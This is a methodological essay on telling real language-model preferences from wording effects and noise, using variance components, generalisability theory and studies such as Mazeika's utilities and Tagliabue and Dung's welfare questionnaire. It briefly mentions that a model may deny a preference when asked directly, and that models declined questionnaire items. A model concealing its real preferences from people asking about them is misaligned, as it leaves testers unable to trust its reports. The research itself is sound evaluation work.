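A reason bears on the options if it explains how the feature makes one of them better. The task provides such a reason for preferring a short review, but the word "choose" does not. The weakness of this criterion is that people can invent a reason for almost anything. In another version of Filipović's example, Herb avoids Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. That reason has no evident bearing on the return, which is all Herb says he wants. A tester can similarly check a model's supposed reason against what the model pursues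 elsewhere.

Endorsement is close to a test that the philosopher James Dreier proposed for Maurice. According to Mamou, the test is to ask Maurice whether he cares how mountaineering relates to the particular alternative of staying home. If he had not noticed the cycle, or does not care about that relation, the test counts his preferences as irrational. A tester could similarly show a model its two answers and ask whether the difference between the prompts should matter. But the wording of that question can also affect the reply, and a fluent model can justify either choice. Dietrich and List suggest that even people may know which properties they care about better than they know which features of the context made them care. William, for example, might sincerely deny that the chocolate influenced him.

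If a pattern is real, it should hold in cases that weren't used to find it. A model that keeps reviews of Python code short should do the same for another programming language. New cases can also help show which of several possible rules the model follows. If it prefers brevity for readers who wrote the material themselves, it should also keep comments on a user's own essay short. However, patterns based on irrelevant features can hold just as widely. The five small models in Kireyev's hotel test kept choosing by position from one set of hotels to the next.

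Changing only one feature also helps a tester avoid mistaking something that merely accompanies a choice for the reason behind it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. "Prefers red cups" predicts the choices perfectly, although the colour is no part of the person's reason. Swapping the cups would expose the error. Code reviews similarly come with features such as pasted code and technical vocabulary, so a tester should keep the code in place and change only the request, from reviewing it to teaching a beginner with it. This shows whether the task makes the difference, but not that the difference is relevant, since replacing "choose" with "pick" is also a single change that alters the reply.

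The last mark can be quantified. Suppose a tester records whether a model's reply is short or long on each of 20 tasks. Writing out the list takes 20 bits, one for each answer. If the tester began with 30 candidate rules of the form "short only when this feature is present", naming one of them takes log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. Recording the number of exceptions, from 0 to 20, takes another 4.4. A rule with no exceptions therefore needs 9.3 bits, less than half the length of the list. Three exceptions bring the total to 19.5 bits, because the tester also has to specify which tasks they are, and four make the rule longer than the list. With only five tasks, even a perfect rule takes 7.5 bits, compared with 5 for the list, so a pattern in five answers is weak evidence of a rule.

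The last three marks can show that a model's choices follow a pattern, and variance decomposition, which divides the variation by source, can show how much of it each feature accounts for. Neither can distinguish a conditional desire from a wording effect. The tester has to rely on the first two marks for that, and they are easier to fake. A plausible reason is therefore the strongest evidence when it also predicts something new. For example, concern for a reader's time predicts that the model will keep its comments on the user's own essay short.

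### If a model cares about formatting

All of this assumes that testers can recognise a reason to change a preference, but their sense of what matters comes from human life. A model might care about things that people find irrelevant, such as whether a text uses bullet points. Dietrich and List's framework allows for this, because it does not assume that choosers see the options as the researcher does.

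The same difficulty arises with people. Mamou discusses an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most subjects prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the certain programme is described as 400 deaths, most prefer the gamble. Mamou points out that calling them inconsistent assumes that the two descriptions present the same problem and that the subjects care only about how many people live and die. Similar assumptions about a language model are less secure, because testers know less about what matters to it.

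The requirement that a change of preference have a reason is the criterion weakened most, but it still has some force. If a model prefers to write tables, the format is part of the reply, so it clearly bears on the choice. It is harder to see how bullet points in the *question* could give the model a reason to prefer a code review to a tutorial. They might carry information, for instance that the user will send the rest of the material in bullet points too. As in the steak example, the tester can check this by stating that everything else will arrive as plain prose and seeing whether the bullet points still change the preference.

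Endorsement also still applies, but it needs particular care here. Models' self-report scores can rise when a tester adds any formatting task, which suggests a side effect of the extra task more than a liking for one format.

The other three marks do not depend on human ideas about what matters, so they apply to formatting too. But a tester still cannot use them to distinguish a model that cares about bullet points from one that is merely influenced by them. A better test is to offer the model a choice of format. The tester could describe two tasks that differ only in whether their material is in bullet points or prose, and ask in plain prose which the model would take. A model that wants bullet points should pick the task with bullet points, regardless of the order of the options. If bullet points affect its choices only when they appear in the prompt, their effect is more like that of William's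 chocolate.

A tester who takes formatting seriously also has to consider many more possible rules, and some of them will fit by luck. If the tester allows 3,000 candidates instead of 30, naming one takes 11.6 bits. A rule that fits all 20 tasks then needs 15.9 bits, and a rule with one exception needs 20.3, which is more than the list needs. A tester who is open to unfamiliar preferences therefore needs more cases before accepting one.

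## Telling structure from noise with statistics

Suppose a tester gives three models the same four tasks: a code review, a tutorial, a translation and a summary. The tester words each request in the same four ways, for 16 prompts in total, then sends every prompt many times and records whether each reply is short or long. Model A gives a short reply with probability 0.95 in code reviews and 0.10 in the other three tasks, whatever the wording. Model B gives a short reply with probability 0.3125 for every prompt. Model C gives a short reply with probability 0.95 under one of the wordings and 0.10 under the other three, whatever the task.

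All three models write short replies 31.25% of the time overall, because (0.95 + 3 × 0.10)/4 = 0.3125. Two replies drawn at random from the whole grid agree if both are short or both are long, which happens with probability

0.3125² + 0.6875² = 0.57

A consistency score that pools the whole grid is therefore 57% for every model.

The scores differ when both replies must come from the same task. In code reviews, two of model A's replies agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. In each of the other tasks, they agree with probability 0.10² + 0.90² = 0.82. The average over the four tasks is 84%. Model B still scores 57%, and so does model C, because every task contains the same mixture of wordings.

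| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, any two replies | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Agreement within a task | 84% | 57% | 57% |
| Agreement within a wording | 57% | 57% | 84% |
| Variance explained by task | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Variance explained by wording | 0% | 0% | 63% |

For the last two rows, the tester codes a short reply as 1 and a long one as 0. If a reply is short with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.215 for the whole grid. Model A's variance within a single task averages 0.079, which is 37% of the total. This share is random variation, and differences between tasks explain the other 63%.

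Model A's results are the same as model C's with the rows and columns of the grid swapped. A calculation can therefore show that the replies depend on the rows or on the columns, but not whether that reflects a relevant difference or mere phrasing. The tester made that judgement before calculating anything, by labelling one side of the grid "task" and the other "wording".

### Repeating the identical prompt

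In practice, a tester has to estimate these probabilities. Sending the same prompt again isolates random variation, because nothing else has changed.

PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, the documentation of a software package, describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini made workplace decisions such as where to send a support ticket. When the model answered each menu of actions 20 times at temperature 0.7, only 8 to 12% of the menus produced mixed answers. At temperature zero, adding a third action sometimes reversed the model's choice between the first two. In one case it chose a phone interview over putting a job candidate on hold, but chose the hold when rejection was also an option. PrefGraph concludes that the inconsistency is structural and not noise. The totals alone don't establish this, because there were only 37 reversals across 1,250 three-option menus, few enough that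 all of them could have involved menus with mixed answers. The tester would have to check whether the reversals involved menus that produced the same answer all 20 times.

Even 20 identical answers leave some doubt. A model that gives the other answer 14% of the time would still produce 20 identical answers in a row about 5% of the time.

Wording effects need to be measured separately from random variation. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates random variation from ten repetitions of one prompt, and sensitivity to phrasing from 30 versions of the prompt at temperature zero. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, its random variation is treated as undefined rather than zero, so that a model that always refuses does not look perfectly stable. Temperature zero keeps most of the random variation out of the phrasing estimate, but it can exaggerate small effects,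 because a phrasing that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% changes the answer every time.

### Why too few repetitions make noise look like structure

Model B has no structure, but a small sample of its replies will usually seem to have some. If the tester sends each of the 16 prompts five times, there is a 44% chance that at least one prompt gets four or five short replies. On average, two or three other prompts get no short replies. Someone who looked only at those prompts could easily invent a rule that explains them.

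The same thing happens to the variance. If *N* replies fall into *k* groups and the groups make no difference, the groups will still appear to explain, on average,

(*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1)

of the variance. With two replies to each of the 16 prompts, this is 15/31, so the prompts seem to explain 48% of model B's variance. With 20 replies each, the figure is 5%. With a single reply each, it is 100%, because no prompt has a second reply that could differ from the first.

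*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) criticizes studies that take one sample per prompt, because an apparent effect of the prompt could be chance. A tester who ignores this will overestimate what prompts do.

Standard methods subtract the share that noise is expected to produce. For model B the corrected estimate averages zero, but any one test can give a higher or lower value. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) therefore simulated 200 studies in which the elicitation method had no effect. The analysis still attributed 28% of the differences between models' preferences to the method on average, and more than 36.5% in one simulation out of 20. These figures, rather than zero, are the right baseline for the 87.6% that Hung found in real models. The baseline is this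 high partly because the methods differ in precision and because Hung sets negative estimates to zero, a common practice that stops chance overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out.

### Crossing tasks with wordings

Models A and C can be told apart only because the tester tried every task with every wording, which is called a crossed design. Suppose the tester had written just four prompts, one per task, and had happened to use model C's special wording for the code review. Both models would have replied briefly to the code review 95% of the time and to everything else 10% of the time, so repeating the prompts would not have distinguished them.

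A crossed design also reveals *interactions*, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a model might write short code reviews under three wordings and long ones under the fourth. The tester then has evidence of both a task effect and a wording effect, and can say how large each is.

Haase and colleagues gave 12 models the same 10 prompts and collected 100 responses for each combination of model and prompt. The prompts asked for uses of a plastic bottle, and an automated system scored the ideas for originality.

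| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model and prompt together | 12% | 11% |
| Random variation | 11% | 34% |

These *variance components*, the amounts of variation that each source contributes, depend on what the tester measures. Changing the prompt had a large effect on how original the ideas were but hardly any on how many there were. The 36% combines the effects of changing the wording and changing the instruction. Some of the ten prompts only rephrased the request, reordered it or added spelling mistakes, while others gave the model a creative persona or an example to follow. Finding the wording effect would require analysing the first group separately.

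Many benchmarks do not apply the same prompt variations to every question. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how rewording affects models' accuracy, makes a separate set of altered versions for each question. Its main analysis splits the variance between questions and prompts, with no separate term for repeated runs, so it treats the prompt share as an upper limit on the effect of rewording.

### How far a result generalises

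*Generalisability theory* uses variance components to estimate how well a result would hold up under other conditions that the tester considers equally acceptable. Researchers have long used it for language tests marked by several human raters. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) adapts it to language models.

The tester first names the *object of measurement*, meaning whatever the scores should distinguish, and then the *facets*, the conditions over which the result should hold. In the code review example, the object could be the task, and the facets the wording and the repetition. The generalisability coefficient is then

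G = σ²(task) / [σ²(task) + σ²(task × wording)/*w* + σ²(random)/(*w* × *r*)]

where σ² means variance, *w* is the number of wordings and *r* is the number of replies per prompt. A coefficient of 1 means that a new set of wordings and replies would rank the tasks in exactly the same way. A wording that makes every reply shorter does not lower G, because it leaves the order of the tasks alone. When absolute levels matter, Kishore recommends a second coefficient that does count such shifts.

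For model A, with one wording and one reply per task, G is 0.135/(0.135 + 0.079) = 0.63. With five replies per task, G rises to 0.90. For models B and C, G is zero no matter how many replies the tester collects, because neither model treats the tasks differently.

Repetition helps model A because chance is the only thing obscuring its pattern. It helps less when results also vary between prompts and models, as in Kishore's worked example. There, three language models score 120 written requests from learners of English, using four versions of the same instructions, five times each. The data are artificial, so they illustrate the method and do not describe real models. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agree almost perfectly, at about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Yet a single score has a G of only 0.74 when the result is meant to hold for other models and prompts.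 Running the same prompt five times raises this only to 0.78, because the extra runs reduce only the last term of the formula. Four calls spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88.

Hung's study of real models shows the same thing for preferences. Doubling the repetitions from five to ten raised G from 0.35 to 0.38, but doubling the number of elicitation methods would raise it to 0.52.

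The coefficient also depends on what the tester wants to claim. In Kishore's example, the average over four prompts and three models has a G of 0.93 if the three models stand for language models in general. If the claim concerns only those three, G rises to 0.98, because disagreements between them count as part of what is being measured. A tester who made wording the object of measurement would get 0.63 for model C from one reply per wording, which is the same as model A gets when the task is the object.

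Deciding which prompts are equivalent is, in Kishore's words, "a substantive decision, not a technical one". A paraphrase that adds a criterion measures something else, and near-identical paraphrases hide the effect of wording. Kishore suggests that two experts check the prompts before anyone collects data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) is stricter and requires the prompts to have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

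A high coefficient can also come from a shared bias. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated models' scores. The bias raised the variance that the analysis counted as signal, and the scores still agreed well with those of the simulated human raters. Only a direct test for length revealed the bias.

### Predicting cases the tester has not used

Predicting held-back replies measures how well a pattern extends to new cases. A tester who has worked out model A's rule will guess "short" for code reviews and "long" for everything else, and will be right for (0.95 + 3 × 0.90)/4 ≈ 91% of new replies. Always guessing "long" would be right 69% of the time. For models B and C, knowing the task doesn't raise accuracy above 69%.

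The choice of cases to hold back matters as much as the accuracy. If the tester finds model A's rule using three of the wordings, it will work equally well on the fourth. With model C, a tester who started with the three ordinary wordings would predict long replies under the fourth and be right 5% of the time. If the tester held back replies at random instead, all four wordings would appear in both halves of the data and the tester would miss this failure.

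*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, for instance, fitted utilities to pairwise choices and then used them to predict unseen choices of the same kind. The high accuracy shows that one ranking summarises a model's answers to that kind of question, but it cannot show whether the ranking would hold for other kinds.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used a harder test. They had models play three games in which a player's own payoff can conflict with other players' payoffs or with the environment. They fitted their account of a model's choices to some scenarios and tested it on others they had held back. They also fitted it to one game and used it to predict choices in the others, where it still had some predictive value.

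Random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be. Nobody can predict more than 91% of model A's replies, even if they know its exact probabilities. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates this limit for real models, whose advantage over one another varies by prompt. A single response measures that prompt-specific advantage with a reliability of 0.48, so even a perfect predictor could explain only 48% of the variance in single responses. If a rule explains 40% of that variance, a tester should compare that figure with the 48% limit before calling the rule weak.

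### Searching many conditions at once

Testers often try many conditions and report the ones that seem to matter. If a tester runs independent tests on 30 conditions that have no effect, using the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.17% for 30 features. This makes false discoveries rare, but the tester will also miss real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. The tester ranks the *m* results from the smallest *p*-value to the largest and compares the *k*th *p*-value with 5% × *k*/*m*. The tester then accepts the last result whose *p*-value falls below its threshold and every result before it.

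Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of contexts for five models and six kinds of question, which made 300 tests. About 15 would have been significant if context had no effect, but they found far more. They asked each question 20 times in every context to separate the effect from noise, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction in a second analysis of the rankings.

Neither correction helps if the tester tries dozens of features informally and counts only the last one as a test. Holding back some data until the rule is fixed protects against this too.

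### Children at a summer camp

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. For much of the twentieth century, they looked for personality in behaviour that stays the same across situations, and found less consistency than they expected. Many responded by averaging over situations and treating the remaining variation as error. In 1994, Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright tested whether that variation was noise. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes the study in detail.

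Observers followed children aged 7 to 13 through six weeks at a residential summer camp, for an average of 167 hours per child. They recorded how each child behaved in five situations:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened them
- another child approached them in a friendly way
- an adult praised them
- an adult warned them
- an adult punished them with time out

To make this list, the researchers first asked children and staff to describe others at the camp, and noted the conditions people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses".

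They then adjusted each child's score in every situation for how children at the camp typically behaved in it. This removed any pattern that all the children shared, such as being more aggressive when teased than when praised, and left each child's own profile. They split the observations into two sets and checked whether each child's profile in one matched their profile in the other. If the variation had been noise, the average correlation would have been zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk, and all four were statistically significant.

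One child was much more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less so when a peer approached in a friendly way. Another child was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way. Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a textbook figure based on the study, shows two children with similar overall levels of aggression but very different profiles. Models with the same average can differ in a similar way.

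Mischel and Shoda call such a profile a behavioural signature, with the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". The study shows that averaging over situations discards a stable pattern in behaviour. The correlations are moderate and individual children varied a lot, so not every child necessarily had a clear signature.

They also reanalysed a study of conscientiousness in 63 college students. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their profiles were far more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with almost zero for the rest. People's sense of being consistent may therefore reflect a stable pattern of variation.

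In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar analysis on language models. They measured 20 behavioural tendencies, such as taking financial risks, in four settings: the model choosing for itself, giving everyday advice, advising on a task and carrying out a task. Within a setting, profiles from two halves of the questions had an average correlation of 0.93. Across settings, the same model's profiles had an average correlation of 0.76, with individual comparisons ranging from 0.37 to 0.97. Because the correlation within a setting is so high, noise explains little of the drop. The 0.93 is not directly comparable with the camp figures, because Liu and colleagues compared the rates themselves, so tendencies that all models share may raise the correlation. The camp researchers removed the shared pattern first.

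### Separate measures of consistency

The same approach can replace a single consistency score with several. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose this for human annotators, the people whose ratings companies use to train language models. They distinguish four measures:

- consistency over time, when the annotator rates the same item again
- consistency of framing, when the wording changes and the meaning does not
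- consistency of order, when the options or items appear in a different sequence
- consistency across items that concern the same value

The first two are easy to calculate for the invented models. The table adds a third comparison, between different tasks under the same wording.

| Two replies to... | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identical prompt | 84% | 57% | 84% |
| The same task in different wordings | 84% | 57% | 48% |
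| Different tasks in the same wording | 48% | 57% | 84% |

Each model now has a different set of scores. Model A becomes inconsistent when the task changes, model B is inconsistent even when nothing changes, and model C becomes inconsistent when the wording changes.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the first two kinds of inconsistency in existing data. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Of the pairs of ratings for requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% differed by more than 30 points.

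They had to make that judgement themselves. A computer had matched seven pairs of requests by similarity, but in four of them one request was more harmful than the other, so an annotator could rate the two differently and still be consistent. They also relied on judgement to explain the inconsistencies. Of 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave clearly different ratings to identical content, they attributed 25 to the annotator having no real opinion and 14 to an opinion formed on the spot. The size of the difference did not determine which explanation applied. A greeting gives people little to have an opinion about, while a chatbot's neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem either balanced or evasive.

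Discarding the least consistent annotators can skew the results. In PluriHarms, these annotators also tended to rate requests as less harmful, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A consistent annotator could still be answering a different question from everyone else. For example, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could pass all four checks.

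## Experiments that change only the wording

A tester who rewords a question without changing its meaning should get the same answer, apart from random variation. Two papers from early 2025 tested whether this holds for language models. One found preferences that persisted after translation into Arabic, and the other found survey answers that shifted when the response options were listed in reverse order.

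### Rankings over 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues offered 18 open and 5 proprietary models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They report that preferences become more coherent as models become larger and more capable. Larger models chose more decisively and more often stuck with the same outcome when the options swapped places. The chance of a circular choice among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. Fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* shows that such utilities also accurately predict the choices of seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini.

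Mazeika and colleagues then varied the wording for two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the capitalisation and punctuation, added typing errors, and replaced "prefer" with "select". They also replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, and placed the question after pages of unrelated software engineering material. For each version they fitted a new set of utilities and correlated it with the others. The correlations were high, far above those for randomly generated utilities.

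Later work on attitudes to risk supports the same conclusion. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' scores on a risk survey predict how they evaluate dilemmas under each of three versions of the prompt. The relationship is stronger when the models reason more before answering.

Two wordings can produce highly correlated utilities and still reverse many choices, because some of the 500 outcomes are much further apart in value than others. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and each wording shifts each outcome's utility by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities from two wordings then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 0.3²), or 0.92. The two wordings almost never disagree about a pair of outcomes whose utilities differ by 2, but they disagree 43% of the time when the utilities differ by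 only 0.2. The checks are therefore stronger evidence that the broad ranking is stable than that close choices are. They also don't test a change of task, which Trhlik and colleagues found moves choices far more than a paraphrase does.

### What the fitted model calls noise

The Thurstone model behind these utilities treats any inconsistency that a single ranking cannot explain as independent noise.

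Chawla and colleagues found circular choices that this kind of noise cannot produce. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B had to choose which of two people a runaway car should kill. It chose to kill a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured killing the old woman rather than the athlete.

They suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

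- A > B > C
- B > C > A
- C > A > B

The model will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of two-thirds. Each individual ranking is consistent, but combined they produce a cycle.

A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single one. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, though the method becomes less reliable at five. Several rankings can also come from patchy knowledge, so each one isn't necessarily a separate set of values. It took almost five rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two US cities has more people, even though that question has a correct answer.

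### Surveys of cultural values

Many researchers give language models surveys designed for people and conclude that a model's values resemble those of a particular country. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much such conclusions depend on the survey's format. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They reversed the direction of the response scale and asked for either an option's number or its text.

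On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A researcher could therefore match a model to a different country by renumbering the options. This comparison does not show that models are less stable than people, because nobody gave the human respondents both formats. People's survey answers also depend on how the options are presented.

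A second experiment used cover letters for technology jobs. GPT-4o rewrote each letter in two versions that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated 600 of these pairs. Switching between rating scales with four, five and six points had effects of at most 0.088. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach had effects of up to 0.367. An applicant wants to get the job and a manager wants to find a good employee, so they have different reasons to like a letter. This makes the larger effect harder to classify as a wording effect, although Khan and colleagues consider the change of role trivial.

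The paper also reports that a model's position on a few cultural dimensions predicts little about its position on the rest. The same was true of the human data, so the finding is a reason to avoid short surveys, not evidence that models are unstable.

### Adding a neutral answer

Khan and colleagues also re-examined one of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and it favoured some countries over others. They then added a midpoint labelled "No preference", and GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

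Adding a response option changes more than the wording, because it lets the model express something it could not express before. The result has at least two explanations. GPT-4o may be indifferent between countries and follow an arbitrary habit when it has to choose, or it may have a slight preference that it does not express when it can decline to choose. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated the second possibility, noting that a model may deny such a preference if asked about it directly.

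The striking exchange rate does not settle the matter, because a very slight preference can produce one. Mazeika and colleagues describe the utility of saving *N* lives in a country with the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). Suppose that doubling the number of lives saved adds only 0.1 to the utility. An exchange rate of ten to one then requires a gap of 0.33 between b₁ and b₂. With a noise term of 1 for each outcome, the model would choose the first country in 59% of choices between equal numbers of lives. These figures are invented, but they show how a model could have a large exchange rate and still give a neutral answer whenever that option is available.

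### A well-being questionnaire with small additions

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether a model describes itself the same way after changes that should not matter. They adapted Carol Ryff's psychological questionnaire, which has 42 statements about autonomy, mastery of one's environment, personal growth, relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. One adapted statement is "I value engaging in mutual and thoughtful exchanges with others".

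The model rated each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The scoring reversed the ratings for half of the statements, so that a higher total meant greater reported well-being. Totals could range from 42 to 294. Each statement went to a fresh instance of the model with no memory of the other answers.

Most of the models that Tagliabue and Dung tried refused to answer such questions. They settled on Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Hermes 3.1 70B, an open model. Each model completed the questionnaire 20 times at temperature 0.7 with the basic prompt, and 20 more times with each of five additions:

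- **Code block:** return the whole response as a Python string inside a code block.
- **Symbols:** end every sentence with a random mathematical symbol.
- **Flowers:** add a flower emoji after every word.
- **Dialogue:** first rate whether a conversation between two anxious people is suitable for a national newspaper.
- **Cats:** assume a dislike of cats for this conversation.

The table gives the average totals.

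| Condition | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 177.7 | 170.3 | 210.0 | 160.7 |
| Code block | 204.0 | 190.6 | 212.6 | 165.2 |
| Symbols | 194.1 | 172.2 | 194.4 | 173.4 |
| Flowers | 199.1 | 175.0 | Mostly refused | 182.9 |
| Dialogue | 198.7 | 202.2 | 253.1 | 167.3 |
| Cats | 195.5 | 198.0 | 235.7 | 154.7 |

Opus 4's average rose by 26 points when it had to answer in a code block. Its totals varied little within each condition (the standard deviation was below 5), so random variation does not explain the change. Sonnet 3.7 gained 43 points after reading the dialogue. In the flower condition, the model declined to rate many statements, usually because it said an AI should not, and Tagliabue and Dung had to exclude those results.

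The answers were nevertheless coherent within almost every condition. Tagliabue and Dung counted a questionnaire as coherent if its scores had a standard deviation below 2 in at least four of the six areas. All of Opus 4's questionnaires passed in all conditions. Random answers from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of exactly 2, so dozens of random questionnaires could not all pass by luck, though one could. A model that agreed with everything would fail because it would contradict itself on the reversed items.

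Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the questionnaire does not measure one stable state of welfare. They compare the results to tuning a radio, where a small turn of the dial brings in a different but equally clear station.

### What the profiles could be

Opus 4's score rose under all five additions. The size of the rises is much better evidence that the additions had an effect than their shared direction is. The smallest rise was 16.5 points, about 12 times its standard error, so an unlucky baseline cannot explain it. All five comparisons use the same 20 baseline runs, so they are not independent. If the additions made no difference, the baseline would still have the lowest average of the six conditions one time in six, whereas five independent comparisons would all show a rise only one time in 32.

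The scoring could still distort the totals. A script searched each reply for a number and recorded the answer as missing if it found two different ones. Tagliabue and Dung kept questionnaires with up to eight missing answers. If the script left missing answers out of the sum, four of them would lower Opus 4's total by about 17 points. An addition that made replies tidier could then raise the total without changing any ratings. Tagliabue and Dung logged the missing answers and published the raw data, so other researchers can check this.

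They also found that all four models scored lower on average at temperature 0.7 than in a single run at temperature zero. For the Claude models, the difference was about a tenth of a point per statement. Sampling can easily explain a drop of that size without any change in self-assessment. If a model's most likely rating for a statement is 7, temperature zero always produces 7, but sampling occasionally produces a 6. Hermes dropped by 18 points, which is harder to explain this way.

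Another possibility is that the additions make models less cautious. A model that answers "neither agree nor disagree" to everything scores 168. With the basic prompt, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Hermes all scored within 10 points of that, and these are the three models whose scores mostly rose. Sonnet 3.7 started 42 points above it, and its scores moved in both directions. Tagliabue and Dung mention that models trained to express uncertainty about themselves may give artificially neutral answers. An extra instruction might weaken that habit, so that a model reports greater well-being merely because it chooses the neutral answer less often. Neutral answers would also pass the coherence test perfectly, since identical scores have a standard deviation of zero. However, a mixture of high and low scores can also total about 168, so the individual answers need to be checked to test this explanation.

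The results do not support the idea that Opus 4 assesses itself differently because its circumstances have changed. Tagliabue and Dung observe that its score rose whenever it had anything to do besides rating the statement, and having a task could plausibly give a model more sense of purpose. But if that were the reason, more demanding tasks should raise the score more. The code block, which they consider the least disruptive of the three formatting instructions, raised it most. The instruction about cats raised it by 18 points, even though it gave Opus 4 nothing to do unless someone mentioned cats. The other models' results do not support this explanation either. Sonnet 4 gained 20 points from the code block and almost nothing from the symbols, while Hermes gained most from the flowers.

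The changes that the formatting instructions caused are therefore best described as a wording effect, provided the missing answers do not account for them. The dialogue is less clear, because it adds emotional material that a person might also compare themselves with. If Opus 4 were assessing itself in light of having a task, the increase should be concentrated in areas such as purpose and mastery. If it were just being less cautious, neutral answers should become rarer in all six areas.

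### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some apparent wording effects come from how the model's answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. They compared conventional automatic scoring with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

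The conventional method for scoring multiple-choice questions uses the probability the model assigns to each option and ignores its written reply. Under this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions on a set of science questions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the second model read the replies instead. Human annotators largely agreed with the second model's judgments. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from the evaluation rather than the models.

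This criticism applies to some preference tests more than others. A script can easily misread a paragraph that explains a rating. There is less room for error when a model replies only "A" or "B", so scoring errors are unlikely to explain changes in ordinary forced choices.

Individual answers can also change while overall accuracy stays stable. The human annotators checked Gemma-2's replies to 50 of the science questions. For 14% of those questions, at least one version of the instructions changed whether the answer was correct, though the model's overall accuracy barely changed. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 27%. These figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. In a preference test, where no answer is wrong, a change between any two answers matters.

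### Flips that cancel out

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed thousands of meaningless made-up words before factual questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the extra text and 20 with it to estimate how the probability of a correct answer changed. The usual measure of robustness is the average of Δᵢ, the change for question *i*, in which gains and losses cancel. They also calculated the average of |Δᵢ|, which ignores the direction of each change.

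The table shows results in percentage points for one benchmark, MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Change in overall accuracy | Average size of change per question | Average drop in the worst tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

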